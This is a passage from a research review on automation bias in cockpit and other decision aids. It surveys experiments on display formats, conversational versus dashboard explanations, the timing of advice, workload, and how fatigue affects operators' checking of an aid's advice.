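A designer could show the disagreement, for instance by marking where two weather pictures differ. The 737 flights suggest that bringing the sources together helps pilots notice conflicts. The mark would have to be specific, because a warning that appears every time doesn't show which instruction to doubt. In Skitka's second experiment, 96 crews of one or two students worked with a similar aid, and half of them saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. The word made no difference to how often they followed wrong instructions.

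A flag that appears only when sources disagree avoids that weakness, but harmless disagreements are common. If two weather sources differed noticeably on one flight in five, and dangerously on one in 500, pilots would see about 100 flags for each dangerous disagreement. Bliss and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people came to mistrust alarms that were often false. Designers could flag only disagreements that would change what the pilot should do, but the system would then have to identify them. Pilots in the 2007 experiment also took longer to reach a diagnosis when their sources conflicted.

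This remedy doesn't help when every source leaves out the same fact. In the Hamburg diversion, there was no traffic data for the aid to contradict. Carroll and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Li in which people treated missing information much like information that agreed.

*Showing the source and age* of each item would address the pilots' most common reason for trust. A storm moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 10 kilometres in ten minutes, so a gap shown on a radar picture that old may have closed. A time label would let the pilot allow for the storm's movement. Bliss and colleagues note that some weather data arrive every minute or two and others much less often, and that pilots may wrongly assume everything on a combined display is equally recent.

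Labels take up space and attention, and crowded displays can hide the hazard they describe. Pilots also have to interpret the labels. Two labels might show that the tablet's picture is eight minutes old and the radar's is current, but the pilot still has to know that heavy rain nearby can keep the radar from detecting a storm behind it. Designers can put the detail one tap away, but Mosier warns against displays that make it hard to find the data pilots need for checking. In the DLR test of optional explanations, several pilots forgot they could open them.

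*Merging the sources into one answer* saves the most effort. Bliss and colleagues report earlier findings that pilots sometimes judge better from integrated information than from separate displays. However, pilots can still see that two radar pictures disagree when both appear on a shared map, but not when they are fused into a single picture. In the earlier wet-runway example, a display that reduced a 69 percent chance of good braking to "braking good" would give the best guess but hide the conflicting report that is the reason to ask for another measurement.

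Merging sources therefore makes most sense where errors do little harm or the crew has no time to investigate. For a decision like a diversion, where the crew has minutes to decide and the stakes are high, the icing results support keeping the underlying condition visible. A merged answer could still include a confidence figure that drops when its inputs disagree, much as McGuirl and Sarter's display showed pilots the aid's changing confidence.

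The last option is to *train pilots to cross-check*, which Skitka's second experiment also tested. Students who were told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.8 of six wrong ones. Those who were told they had to verify them followed 3.3, which was not reliably fewer. Students who were also taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes followed 2.6. The training did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error, but the co-pilots in this experiment also had to do multiplication problems.

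Carroll and colleagues recommend teaching pilots how each source gets its data and why it fails, and then having them practise with unexpected conflicts. In one exercise, pilots imagine that a missing piece of information disagrees with the rest. In another, a pilot hears a radio report of an aircraft five miles west of an airport, while the traffic display shows one five miles east. The pilot should consider that the other pilot may have made a mistake, but also that there may be two aircraft, one missing from the display and one silent on the radio.

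This kind of practice takes simulator time, and most training simulators can't make their systems disagree. Carroll and colleagues suggest that instructors improvise, for example by editing the closed airspace on a tablet or having the simulated controller contradict the traffic display. Too many staged failures could also teach pilots to distrust a source that is nearly always right. The recommendations draw on earlier research and the Florida studies, not on a trial of the full programme. Skitka's students were tested in the same session as their training, so their results don't show whether pilots would still check a reliable aid six months later.

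## Laboratory experiments on format, timing and explanations

Pilots are scarce, so the diversion and icing experiments had groups of eight or nine, and a simulated flight may yield only one or two decisions. Experiments with non-pilots can collect thousands of decisions, each with a known right answer. In many of them, participants also answer before seeing the aid's advice, so researchers can distinguish people the advice misled from people who would have been wrong anyway.

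These experiments are less realistic, however. Participants judge loans, faces or blurred pictures one after another, with nothing else to do and little at stake. They can't ask a controller, and they rarely have the expertise that might make a pilot suspect that a fact is missing. So the results are better evidence about how the form of advice changes people's reliance on it than about how often pilots would make wrong decisions.

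### Conversation or dashboard

The two assistants in the Telluride experiment differed in content as well as form. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) kept the underlying content much the same in both formats in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They had 57 people review past alerts from a program that detects cyberattacks on drones. All had experience with AI, but they were not drone operators and were not defending a drone in flight.

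One group of 19 saw only the program's verdicts. Another had a dashboard that showed which measurements had led to each verdict and what would have changed it. The third group could ask questions of a language model, Llama 3.1, which answered in prose from the same analyses. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, and the program was wrong about six of them. Some of its wrong verdicts came with high confidence and some right ones with low confidence, so participants could not reliably tell from the confidence figure whether a verdict was right.

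| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Right first answers kept when the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

People with the conversational assistant scored barely above the 70 percent they would have got by agreeing with every verdict. They still rated the assistant slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a coherent story makes uncertainty less noticeable and gives people less reason to look at the data.

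The last row of the table is less certain than the published statistics imply, because the test results for reliance are several times larger than groups of 19 with this much variation should produce. Going by the averages and their spread, the gap of 0.18 between dashboard and conversation has a standard error of

√(0.44²/19 + 0.29²/19) ≈ 0.12.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15 percent of the time. It would far less often produce one as large as the gap between conversation and the bare verdict.

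*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found a similar pattern in a bigger experiment on loan applications. Its 306 participants judged whether applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Explanations, whether given through a dashboard or a conversation, made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong prediction. Conversations with a language model that answered freely were clearly worse than the dashboard, while scripted conversations were not. Users of the language model also understood less about which facts mattered to the prediction. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

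He and colleagues attribute this to an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people who can follow an explanation overestimate how well they understand the system. If they are right, fluent prose is a bigger problem than the question-and-answer format.

Conversation did not cause this harm in a preliminary experiment by Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*. Forty-two people predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. It predicted, for example, that more people would rent bicycles in high winds. Everyone saw the same charts of how the model worked. Half could also ask a language model about the charts, and the rest had written guidance.

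Both groups ended up with smaller errors than the model, averaging 99 rentals compared with 121, and the groups did not differ from each other. But these participants knew the model was flawed, could judge its claims about wind and weather from experience, and had practised on 16 cases with the right answers shown afterwards. Many also made little use of either kind of help, which would hide a difference between the two.

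Unlike the results above, those in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) concern workload. In the study, 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries used either a dashboard or a chatbot built on GPT-4o to answer questions about the same factory data. After each of three tasks, they rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The last column shows how much lower the chatbot users' workload was, in the units of the study's statistical model, where 0 means no difference.

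| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Workload saved by chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 1.74 |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 0.91 |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 0.78 |

The chatbot reduced the managers' effort most on the tasks where they needed the least help. On the hardest task, its users still felt a lower workload but were no more accurate, so workload alone would have been a poor basis for choosing the chatbot. Figliè and colleagues point out that people who compare many facts through a conversation have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them, while a dashboard keeps them in view. A pilot comparing five airports by wind, runway and fuel has the same problem, which may be why nearly all the pilots in the diversion experiment named the table as the most helpful part of the aid.

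The hardest task always came last, so practice and tiredness, as well as difficulty, may have affected the results. The chatbot's advantage in accuracy came mostly from managers who rated their own data skills lowest. Pilots read tables of weather and fuel as part of their job, so they may gain less. The managers said they were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's, whereas the drone experiment recorded what people did.

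A designer could let users ask questions in conversation and show the answers in a fixed display. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes an assistant built this way for predictions of heart disease. A language model identifies which analysis the user wants, and ordinary software shows the result in a set layout. The model never receives the result, so it can't misstate a number or make a doubtful result sound certain. Only five people tried the assistant, and the three the researchers interviewed all wanted it combined with a dashboard. Nobody has tested whether keeping the model away from the results reduces overreliance.

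### When the advice appears

Several pilots in the diversion experiment wanted to see a recommendation only after they had decided. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, tested this idea and two related ones on people without special training. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. They received no feedback on whether their answers were correct.

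In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer either immediately or only if they pressed a key. When they had to press a key, they asked for the answer on about a quarter of the pairs, apparently mostly when they were unsure, and then followed it more often than when it appeared immediately. When they did not ask, they avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed its correct answers. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way.

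In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, but sometimes saw a score for how similar the faces were only if they asked for it. They asked on 13 percent of the pairs and were then less likely to follow the AI, apparently because they already doubted it. Requests were more common when the AI was wrong (20 percent of pairs) than when it was right (12 percent), so their doubts had some basis. But the AI was so rarely wrong that only about one request in eight concerned a real mistake. Most doubts about an aid this accurate will be misplaced, even if people are fairly good at judging when to doubt it.

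In the third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They kept their answer 84 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 41 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces overreliance but makes people reject more correct advice.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful for this experiment. Advice appeared only to people who already disagreed with it, so they were bound to reject it more often than people who saw it on every pair. Counting every decision gives a different picture. Per 1,000 decisions, the published percentages work out as follows:

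| | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong, person wrong | 21 | 28 |
| All wrong decisions | 77 | 68 |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. In 19 of the 28 decisions in which people shared the AI's mistake, they had made it independently, and the AI gave no advice because there was no disagreement.

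A cockpit aid that gives advice only when its answer differs from the pilot's has a serious weakness, because it gives no warning when both are wrong in the same way. It would not have warned the Telluride pilots who made the same error about flaps as the language model. It would also give no warning when a pilot bound for Hamburg thought first of Hanover, a natural choice because it is the usual alternative. Asking for the pilot's choice first helps prevent the aid's advice from displacing a good answer, but it does not catch these shared mistakes.

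### Explanations, trust and responsibility

An explanation should help people see when an aid is wrong, but it may also make the aid look competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI then gave its own answer, and about half the participants also saw which features of the car had pushed that answer up or down. The original model was 98 percent accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

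With such an adviser, people changed a right answer to a wrong one about 1.0 times in the 12 decisions and a wrong answer to a right one about 0.6 times, so the AI made their answers less accurate overall.

Afterwards, participants rated how transparent the AI seemed, how competent it was and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers fitted a statistical model that links these ratings to the number of times each person switched to a wrong answer:

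- a direct link from transparency, −0.255
- a link through greater trust in the AI's competence, +0.211
- a link through giving the AI more of the responsibility, +0.217

People who found the AI transparent were somewhat better at resisting its mistakes than others with the same trust and sense of responsibility. But they also tended to trust it more and feel less responsible themselves. These effects sum to +0.173, which means slightly more switching to wrong answers overall. No comparable links explained switches to right answers.

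These numbers describe how transparent the AI seemed to participants. The researchers controlled only who saw an explanation, which had a weak correlation of 0.105 with switching to wrong answers that could easily be due to chance. Because participants gave their ratings last, having followed the AI could also have given them a reason to rate it as competent. The experiment is better evidence that overreliance is associated with trust and a shifted sense of responsibility than that explanations cause it.

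### Hard decisions and brain activity

People may need explanations most when a decision is hard. *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory test of this idea. The Zhang who led the diversion experiment also worked on this study. Thirty-four people identified objects in 240 pictures, many of them blurred by visual noise. They had six seconds to choose among four answers for each picture. They then saw the picture again, alongside the answer from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time, and answered a second time. For half the pictures, a coloured heat map also showed which part of the image had most influenced the AI.

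The researchers wanted to know how demanding each picture was for each person without stopping to ask, so they inferred workload from EEG. They divided the strength of theta waves at the front of the head, which usually rises with workload, by that of alpha waves further back, which usually falls:

workload index = frontal theta power ÷ parietal alpha power.

If theta doubled and alpha halved, the index would be four times as high. The researchers calculated the index repeatedly during the six seconds of the first answer, before any advice appeared. An algorithm then sorted each person's pictures into low-workload and high-workload groups according to how large and how variable the index was. The groups matched the difficulty the researchers had assigned in advance for 79 percent of the easy and hard pictures, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

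The odds that people would resist wrong advice were about a tenth as high under high workload as under low workload. For example, odds of 9 to 1 (90 percent) would fall to 0.9 to 1 (47 percent). Yet people were no more likely to accept *right* advice, so they had not simply decided to follow the AI. On low-workload pictures, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone, but on high-workload pictures they were less accurate than the AI alone.

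The heat maps had no significant effect in either case. Zhang and colleagues argue that such maps can't reveal most errors, because the AI may use a sensible part of the picture and still misidentify what it shows. Similarly, if a ranking of airports leaves out traffic, the reasons given for an airport's rank may all be true and still not reveal the omission.

The tenfold drop probably overstates the problem. When a person's first answer and the AI's were both wrong but different, the researchers counted a switch to the AI's answer as overreliance but left the case out if the person didn't switch. People made more wrong first answers on hard pictures, so they had more chances to be counted as overreliant on those pictures.

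It is also unclear whether workload was the cause. A person who can't make out the picture has little basis for rejecting advice, even with mental capacity to spare. The result applies most directly to a pilot who faces an unfamiliar failure. It does not show whether a pilot who is busy with the radio would accept bad advice on an otherwise easy decision. An experimenter could test this by keeping the pictures the same and adding a second task.

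### Do long experiments make people complacent?

Volunteers who have already judged dozens of pictures or loans may just want to finish, so experiments of this kind could create some of the overreliance they report. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, by Zhang, Tong and colleagues, tests this possibility directly and lists well-known studies that gave participants between 20 and 50 tasks.

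Forty-seven people read 50 short biographies and guessed each person's occupation, with help from an AI that made exactly one mistake in every five. Some did all 50 in one sitting, while others did ten sets of five at least an hour apart. In the single-sitting group, the share of people who accepted the AI's mistake rose from about 47 percent in the first five biographies to 60 percent in the last five, based on a fitted trend. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

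The objection predicts this, but short sessions did not solve the problem. In one analysis, people in the short sessions accepted more of the AI's mistakes, and in another the two groups did not differ significantly. Many complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have irritated people more than rested them. People may also come to trust an AI as they get used to it, however the work is spread out. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open.

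The objection applies more to the amount of overreliance an experiment finds than to the differences it finds between displays. Boredom should affect dashboard and chatbot users alike if both judge the same 20 alerts. It can't easily explain the EEG result either, because the same people saw easy and hard pictures in varying order. Boredom is also a less likely explanation for the car experiment's results, since that experiment had only 12 decisions.

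Making 50 decisions in a row is nothing like using an emergency aid, because pilots rarely divert. It is closer to using an always-on display, which a pilot might glance at hundreds of times before it is wrong about something important.

### What is still missing from the cockpit

The laboratory and pilot results match most clearly on difficulty, with wrong advice doing the most harm when the task was hard. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots suffered most from it when the icing was unfamiliar, much as people in the EEG experiment did when they could hardly make out the picture. The pilots had relevant training and were flying an aircraft, so the laboratory result probably isn't due only to untrained volunteers and dull tasks.

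The results of Ho and colleagues' experiment and the car experiment match more weakly on explanations. In both, explanations may have persuaded people to accept wrong advice, but neither effect was statistically significant.

Feedback about the AI's errors may explain why the evidence on conversation seems to conflict. People in the drone experiment gave up right answers after talking to a language model, while most pilots at Telluride stopped consulting theirs. The Telluride pilots had just crashed, and the experimenters had told them why. Participants in the face and car experiments never found out when the AI had misled them. Many pilots won't find out either, because they can still land safely at the second-best airport. Pilots could therefore keep trusting a conversational aid through many small failures that they don't notice, even though one dramatic failure could end that trust.

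No experiment has given pilots the same diversion facts once as a table and once through conversation, or tested an aid that responds only after the pilot names an airport. A useful trial would include a case like Hamburg, where the pilot's first choice and the aid's suggestion are likely to be the same mistake. It would also use two-person crews, since a colleague who knows about the traffic may mention it when the aid's output leaves it out.

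## Experiments with tired operators

Few participants in the experiments so far were tired, and theory does not settle whether tired people check an aid less or more. In the clearest test, sleep-deprived people followed a wrong diagnosis far less often than rested ones. But that test involved only 32 engineering students, and later studies only partly support its result.

### A night in the life-support simulator

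Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology published the experiment in 2011. The students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and run the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. In some blocks, an aid named a cause for each fault. For half the students, the aid also carried out the whole response once the student confirmed it.

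The simulator hid the readings needed to check a diagnosis until the student clicked on them, so the researchers could track which ones each student opened. The students also had two smaller jobs, which were to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and to click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

Each student worked one session from 10am to 2pm and another from 4am to 8am, after getting up at 8am the previous morning. A session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available only in the middle three. The researchers had trained the students to find faults by hand and warned them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. In the first session, all 18 of its diagnoses were correct. In the second, a week later, it gave another 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Half the students received the wrong diagnosis in their daytime session and the other half in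 their night session.

Seven of the 16 daytime students followed the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 16 at night did. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The test counts gaps in both directions because theory gave no clear prediction. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, that probability would have been 11 percent.

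The daytime students, 44 percent of whom followed the wrong diagnosis, were not unusually careless. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite two earlier experiments with a similar task, in which 21 percent and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The night-time figure of 6 percent is well below both.

The students also checked correct diagnoses more thoroughly at night. They opened 97 percent of the readings needed for a full check, compared with 92 percent by day, and took 22.7 seconds to order a repair instead of 19.6. The extra readings are better evidence of care than the extra three seconds, because sleepiness slows people down, but slowness alone wouldn't make them open more readings.

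The rise in checking from 92 to 97 percent could explain the fall from seven errors to one, because most students were already checking nearly everything and the errors came from those who weren't. Among the daytime students, the seven who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about 76 percent of the necessary readings on average, compared with 95 percent for the other nine, and the seven checked less as time went on. On the wrong diagnosis, they opened 62 percent of the readings, while the other nine opened all of them. At night, checking stayed high throughout.

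The extra care took time and effort. By day, students clicked on the icon slightly faster with the aid (1.9 seconds) than without it (2.0 seconds). At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid, and they rated their effort higher. Their carbon dioxide records did not get significantly worse, so the sleepy students did not neglect everything outside the main task.

### Taking over again

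The more automated aid protected tired students best, as long as it was working. Students who had it found faults as quickly at night as by day. Those whose aid only named the cause were slower at night at first but caught up.

In the last block, when students had no aid, the advantage reversed. Students who had used the more automated aid had considerably more trouble managing faults by hand at night than by day. They took longer to find the cause, and the oxygen level was outside its limits for longer. Students who had used the simpler aid showed no difference between night and day.

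This result is statistically borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 for the time taken to find faults and between 0.05 and 0.09 for the oxygen level. It is more believable because Manzey and colleagues found, in a separate experiment with 56 students and no sleep loss, that the most automated of three aids also caused problems when people had to go back to manual work. Losing sleep seems to make this existing weakness worse.

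A tired crew could face the same problem if an aid picked an airport, programmed the route and then failed during the approach. Pilots who had entered the route themselves would at least have practised the job they now had to take over.

The degree of automation did not affect how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, wrong commands did more harm than wrong diagnoses, but the two findings are compatible. The icing displays gave pilots different information before they decided what to do. In Berlin, both groups read the same wrong diagnosis, and the aids differed only in how much they did after giving it.

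### Five in the morning, without a night awake

The Berlin students were both short of sleep and working at the lowest point of the body clock. Clegg and colleagues used the same simulator to compare a 5am group with a 5pm group, and nobody in either group had stayed up all night. The 5am group still checked more, which suggests that the body clock can produce some of the effect on its own.

Much of this extra checking happened before anything had gone wrong. Once the aid had made a mistake, the two groups checked about equally often. Both groups reacted to the alarm in about 6.7 seconds, so the conspicuous red signal seems to have removed any delay in noticing a fault.

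Averaged over both groups, the results were:

| | Aid correct | Aid wrong for the first time | No aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that were correct | 89% | 17% | 66% |
| Time the oxygen or nitrogen level was out of range | 85 seconds | 177 seconds | 130 seconds |

Neither row differed significantly between morning and afternoon. People did much worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none, but they always handled the fault without the aid last, when they had had more practice.

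Clegg and colleagues nevertheless write that the early group's engagement helped when the aid first failed, because they took extra steps to check the wrong diagnosis. But in a direct test, the difference in how much the two groups' checking changed was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

Training may explain why checking worked better in Berlin. The Berlin students had a four-hour practice session and then had to pass a 45-minute test. Clegg and colleagues' participants had a 30- to 40-minute slide presentation and one five-minute practice block. Without an aid, the Berlin students correctly identified 92 to 96 percent of faults at the first attempt, while only 66 percent of the other group's repairs were correct. A person with less training can open the right reading and still not know that it contradicts the diagnosis.

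### Naval operators and marked sonar images

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 36 active-duty military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants searched sonar images at 7am, 6pm, shortly after midnight and 7am the next day, without sleeping in between.

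In three of the four sessions, an aid drew dashed circles around objects that might be the target. It missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. The operators accepted or rejected each circle and could mark objects the aid had missed. For every object they reported, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| With the aid | Alert | After midnight | 7am next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
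| Wrong circles accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct circles rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Time taken | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |

The tired operators found as many targets as before, but the aid may not be the reason. Each operator searched without it only once, at 7am or 6pm on the first day, when they were alert, so nobody searched without it at night. In those unaided sessions they found 79 percent of the targets, the same as with the aid. In earlier work by the same researchers, operators had also kept up their performance through a night without cues, so Smith and colleagues attribute the steady performance to expertise and practice.

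The fourth row is roughly the chance that an operator was more confident about a correct detection than about a false alarm. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing the two, and 1 would mean that it distinguished them perfectly. The fall from 0.75 to 0.70 means that operators were more confident about the false alarm in about one more of every 20 such comparisons.

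It fell because the operators' average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5, while their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same. In real operations, these confidence ratings help determine what the navy sends to confirm or destroy a suspected threat. A tired operator might therefore make no more mistakes than a rested one but give others less warning about which reports to doubt. A tired captain's confidence that a tablet is right could mislead a first officer in a similar way.

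Fatigue may not have caused the changes in confidence and trust. The night sessions always came last, so by then the operators had also spent longer dealing with the aid's false alarms. Smith and colleagues argue against this explanation because the operators' ratings of how familiar they were with the aid did not change. But people can lose patience with an aid without feeling more familiar with it, and in their conclusion the researchers attribute the loss of trust to "fatigue and/or use".

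The result most relevant to the Berlin experiment is inconclusive. The share of wrong circles that operators accepted fell from 27 percent to 21 and then rose to 23. Smith and colleagues found that these figures were about equally likely whether or not acceptance had really changed. The operators worked faster when tired, while the Berlin students took longer over each diagnosis. The operators could have sped up because of practice or because they wanted to go home.

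### Advice that people cannot check

Sleep loss had the opposite effect in an experiment that gave people nothing to check. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, asked 96 students to estimate flying distances between European cities. About half had been awake for 24 hours. After each estimate, the students saw another person's answer and could change their own. The researchers measured how far they moved towards it:

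weight of advice = change in the estimate ÷ distance between the first estimate and the advice.

A student who first guessed 400 kilometres, was then shown 500 and changed the guess to 450 would have moved halfway, which counts as a weight of 50 percent. The average weight was 43 percent for sleep-deprived students and 34 percent for rested ones.

The students knew that one adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 people at this task and the other 52nd. Tired students gave more weight than rested students to the weaker adviser's advice (34 percent against 22), which was off by 55 percent on average. The difference was less clear with the better adviser (53 percent against 47) and could have been due to chance.

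Giving more weight to advice can be sensible if tiredness makes someone's own judgement worse, so the tired students were not necessarily overrelying on it. Their first estimates were slightly worse than those of rested students, although that difference could be due to chance. Advice made estimates more accurate on average, even when it came from the weaker adviser.

The Berlin students and these students may both have doubted themselves but responded differently because the Berlin students could open more readings, while Häusser and colleagues offered no help except the advice. If this is right, a tired pilot might check an airport ranking thoroughly when the display also shows the wind, fuel and runway figures, but rely on the ranking when the display shows only the recommendation. No experiment has compared the two displays using tired pilots.

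Another small study suggests that tired people remain sensitive to an aid's quality. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tested 22 US Army drone operators in the evening, after duty days of more than 12 hours. Half had an aid that identified targets with 90 percent accuracy, and the others had one with 70 percent accuracy. The most tired operators trusted the 90 percent aid more than less tired operators did, and trusted the 70 percent aid less.

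This evidence is very weak. Wilson and colleagues divided 22 people into three levels of fatigue and two levels of accuracy, leaving fewer than four people per group on average. Scores on the two standard trust questionnaires did not differ between the accurate and inaccurate aids. The operators rated their fatigue after the mission, so an hour with an inaccurate aid could have made them feel more tired. The analysis covered trust, not how often operators verified targets.

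### Why tired people might check more

The Berlin researchers' main explanation is compensation, which in Hockey's model means that tired people protect the main task at the expense of others. The higher effort ratings, the slower responses to the icon and the instruction to check the aid all fit this explanation well.

They also suggest that students clicked on readings such as the oxygen level to stay awake. The 5am group's behaviour supports this, because much of their extra checking came before there was a diagnosis to verify. If this is the main reason for the extra checking, its benefit depends on having spare time, and a display that always shows every reading might remove that benefit by leaving nothing to click on.

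Poor memory could have contributed to the 5am result. A sleepy person who forgets a reading may open it again, and Clegg and colleagues counted every inspection. Forgetfulness explains the Berlin result less easily. Those researchers measured the share of necessary readings each student had opened, so opening the same one twice would not have raised the score.

Evidence is mixed on whether sleep loss makes people less willing to take risks. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* reports an experiment in which a lack of sleep changed neither people's attitudes to risk nor how much information they used overall. When choosing between possible gains, however, they relied less on information that helps to find the best option and more on information that helps to find a good enough one. The review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation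 on Decision-Making* describes a study in which people who chronically slept too little by choice made riskier decisions than normal sleepers. Chronic sleep loss is different from missing one night, but the result gives little reason to expect caution from a pilot at the end of a hard month.

### When the workload is high

Extra checking took little time in the Berlin experiment. The students spent 22.7 seconds per fault deciding whether to accept the aid's diagnosis, or just over two minutes for the six faults in each 40-minute block. At night they spent about 19 seconds more per block. A crew dealing with smoke, a radio call and an approach might not have 19 seconds to spare, and some of their checks would take much longer than clicking on a gauge.

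The Berlin researchers suggest that the effect may hold only when overall workload is fairly low. Clegg and colleagues' other task, which involved watching for warning lights, gives some support for this, since people missed more lights at 5am only when a simultaneous task was at its hardest. Watching for a light is simpler than verifying a diagnosis, but the result suggests that compensation has a limit. The Berlin students' main job was diagnosis, while a pilot in a diversion also has to fly the aircraft.

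### When the operator is a trained pilot

Training could make the extra checking more effective. Pilots know what a plausible fuel figure looks like, so they are less likely than Clegg and colleagues' participants to open the right reading and miss its meaning. Smith and colleagues' operators are the closest comparison, and their detection did not decline through the night. But the researchers did not record how carefully the operators examined each circle, so we can't tell from that study whether experts verify more when tired.

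Experience doesn't protect every skill from sleep loss. PsyPost's *New research highlights why sleep loss poses an insidious threat* describes a study in which sleep-deprived pilots became slower and less accurate at flight calculations after 15 hours awake. As they became more sleep-deprived, they also found it harder to answer questions about their situation during the flight. However, the accuracy of their fuel calculations did not fall significantly. Perhaps the pilots took more care with the calculations that mattered most, though a single exception could also be due to chance.

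A pilot who checks an aid's figures has to do some of these calculations, or at least notice when a result looks wrong. A tired pilot may therefore be more willing to check but less able to do it well. The Berlin experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem, because the students could verify a diagnosis mostly by reading a few values and recognising a pattern they had recently practised. The readings also always gave them enough information to reject the wrong diagnosis, whereas the display in the Hamburg diversion left out the traffic.

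### After hours of monotony

Long, quiet work seems to have another effect on how people use an aid. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes an experiment in which 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. They had about two small jobs a minute and rated the workload at only 36 out of 100. In the harder of two image tasks, an aid marked tanks as enemies, and the students had to decide whether it was right. The aid was correct 87 percent of the time for half of the students and 60 percent of the time for the others.

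Wohleber expected tired students to agree with the aid more often to save effort, but on the tank task they agreed with it less and less, especially when it was unreliable. This could look like the Berlin result, with tired people becoming harder to mislead. *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues, 2016) had already reported a decline in reliance from the same experiment, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

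However, if the students had been checking more carefully, their decisions should have become more accurate. With the unreliable aid, accuracy on the tank task held steady for about 45 minutes and then fell for an hour. Students also left more images unexamined after the first 45 minutes. They came to agree less often even with the aid that was right 87 percent of the time, although it was accurate enough that ignoring it was a poor strategy.

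Wohleber suggests that the students saw judging the aid's advice as an extra task and stopped doing it. The decline in agreement does not closely match the decline in accuracy, so ignoring the aid probably wasn't the only problem. But this explanation fits the pattern better than extra vigilance does. It also means researchers can't use a count of how often tired pilots reject an aid's advice to determine whether the pilots are checking it. They would need to record which data the pilots looked at, as the Berlin group did.

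Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes. The students could see on the map that the drones were close to the end of their routes, and they probably made a final effort. This suggests that much of the earlier decline came from a loss of motivation, since the students could still do the task after two hours of work.

Monotony and lost sleep can combine. NASA researchers studying partly automated cars found that passively supervising the car can make drivers more prone to sleepiness, especially if they are already short of sleep. The Berlin students had to deal with a fault every six or seven minutes, which gave them a regular reason to stay alert. A crew on a quiet night flight may go for hours without a fault. When the aid then gives a wrong diagnosis, the crew may be as short of sleep as the students were, but without the regular faults that kept the students checking.

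## Measurements and surveys of how fatigue builds up

A tired crew may check an aid too rarely or check it badly, so designers need to know how soon people who supervise automation start to tire. The best timings come from driving simulators. In one experiment, half of the well-rested people who only had to sit in an automated car looked moderately tired within about 35 minutes. Rested people who drove by hand showed few signs of tiredness after an hour. It is much less clear whether a display can speed up or delay fatigue, partly because every common measure of fatigue also changes for other reasons.

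### What the measures can confuse

| Measure | Possible sign of fatigue | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Eyelid closure | Eyes closed for more of the time | Looking down, for example at a tablet |
| Blinks | More frequent blinks, then longer ones | Stress or fright |
| EEG | Stronger theta waves, weaker beta waves | High workload, which also strengthens theta |
| Reaction-time test | Slow or missing responses | Boredom with the test |
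| Self-report | Higher ratings of sleepiness | Boredom, or expecting to be tired |

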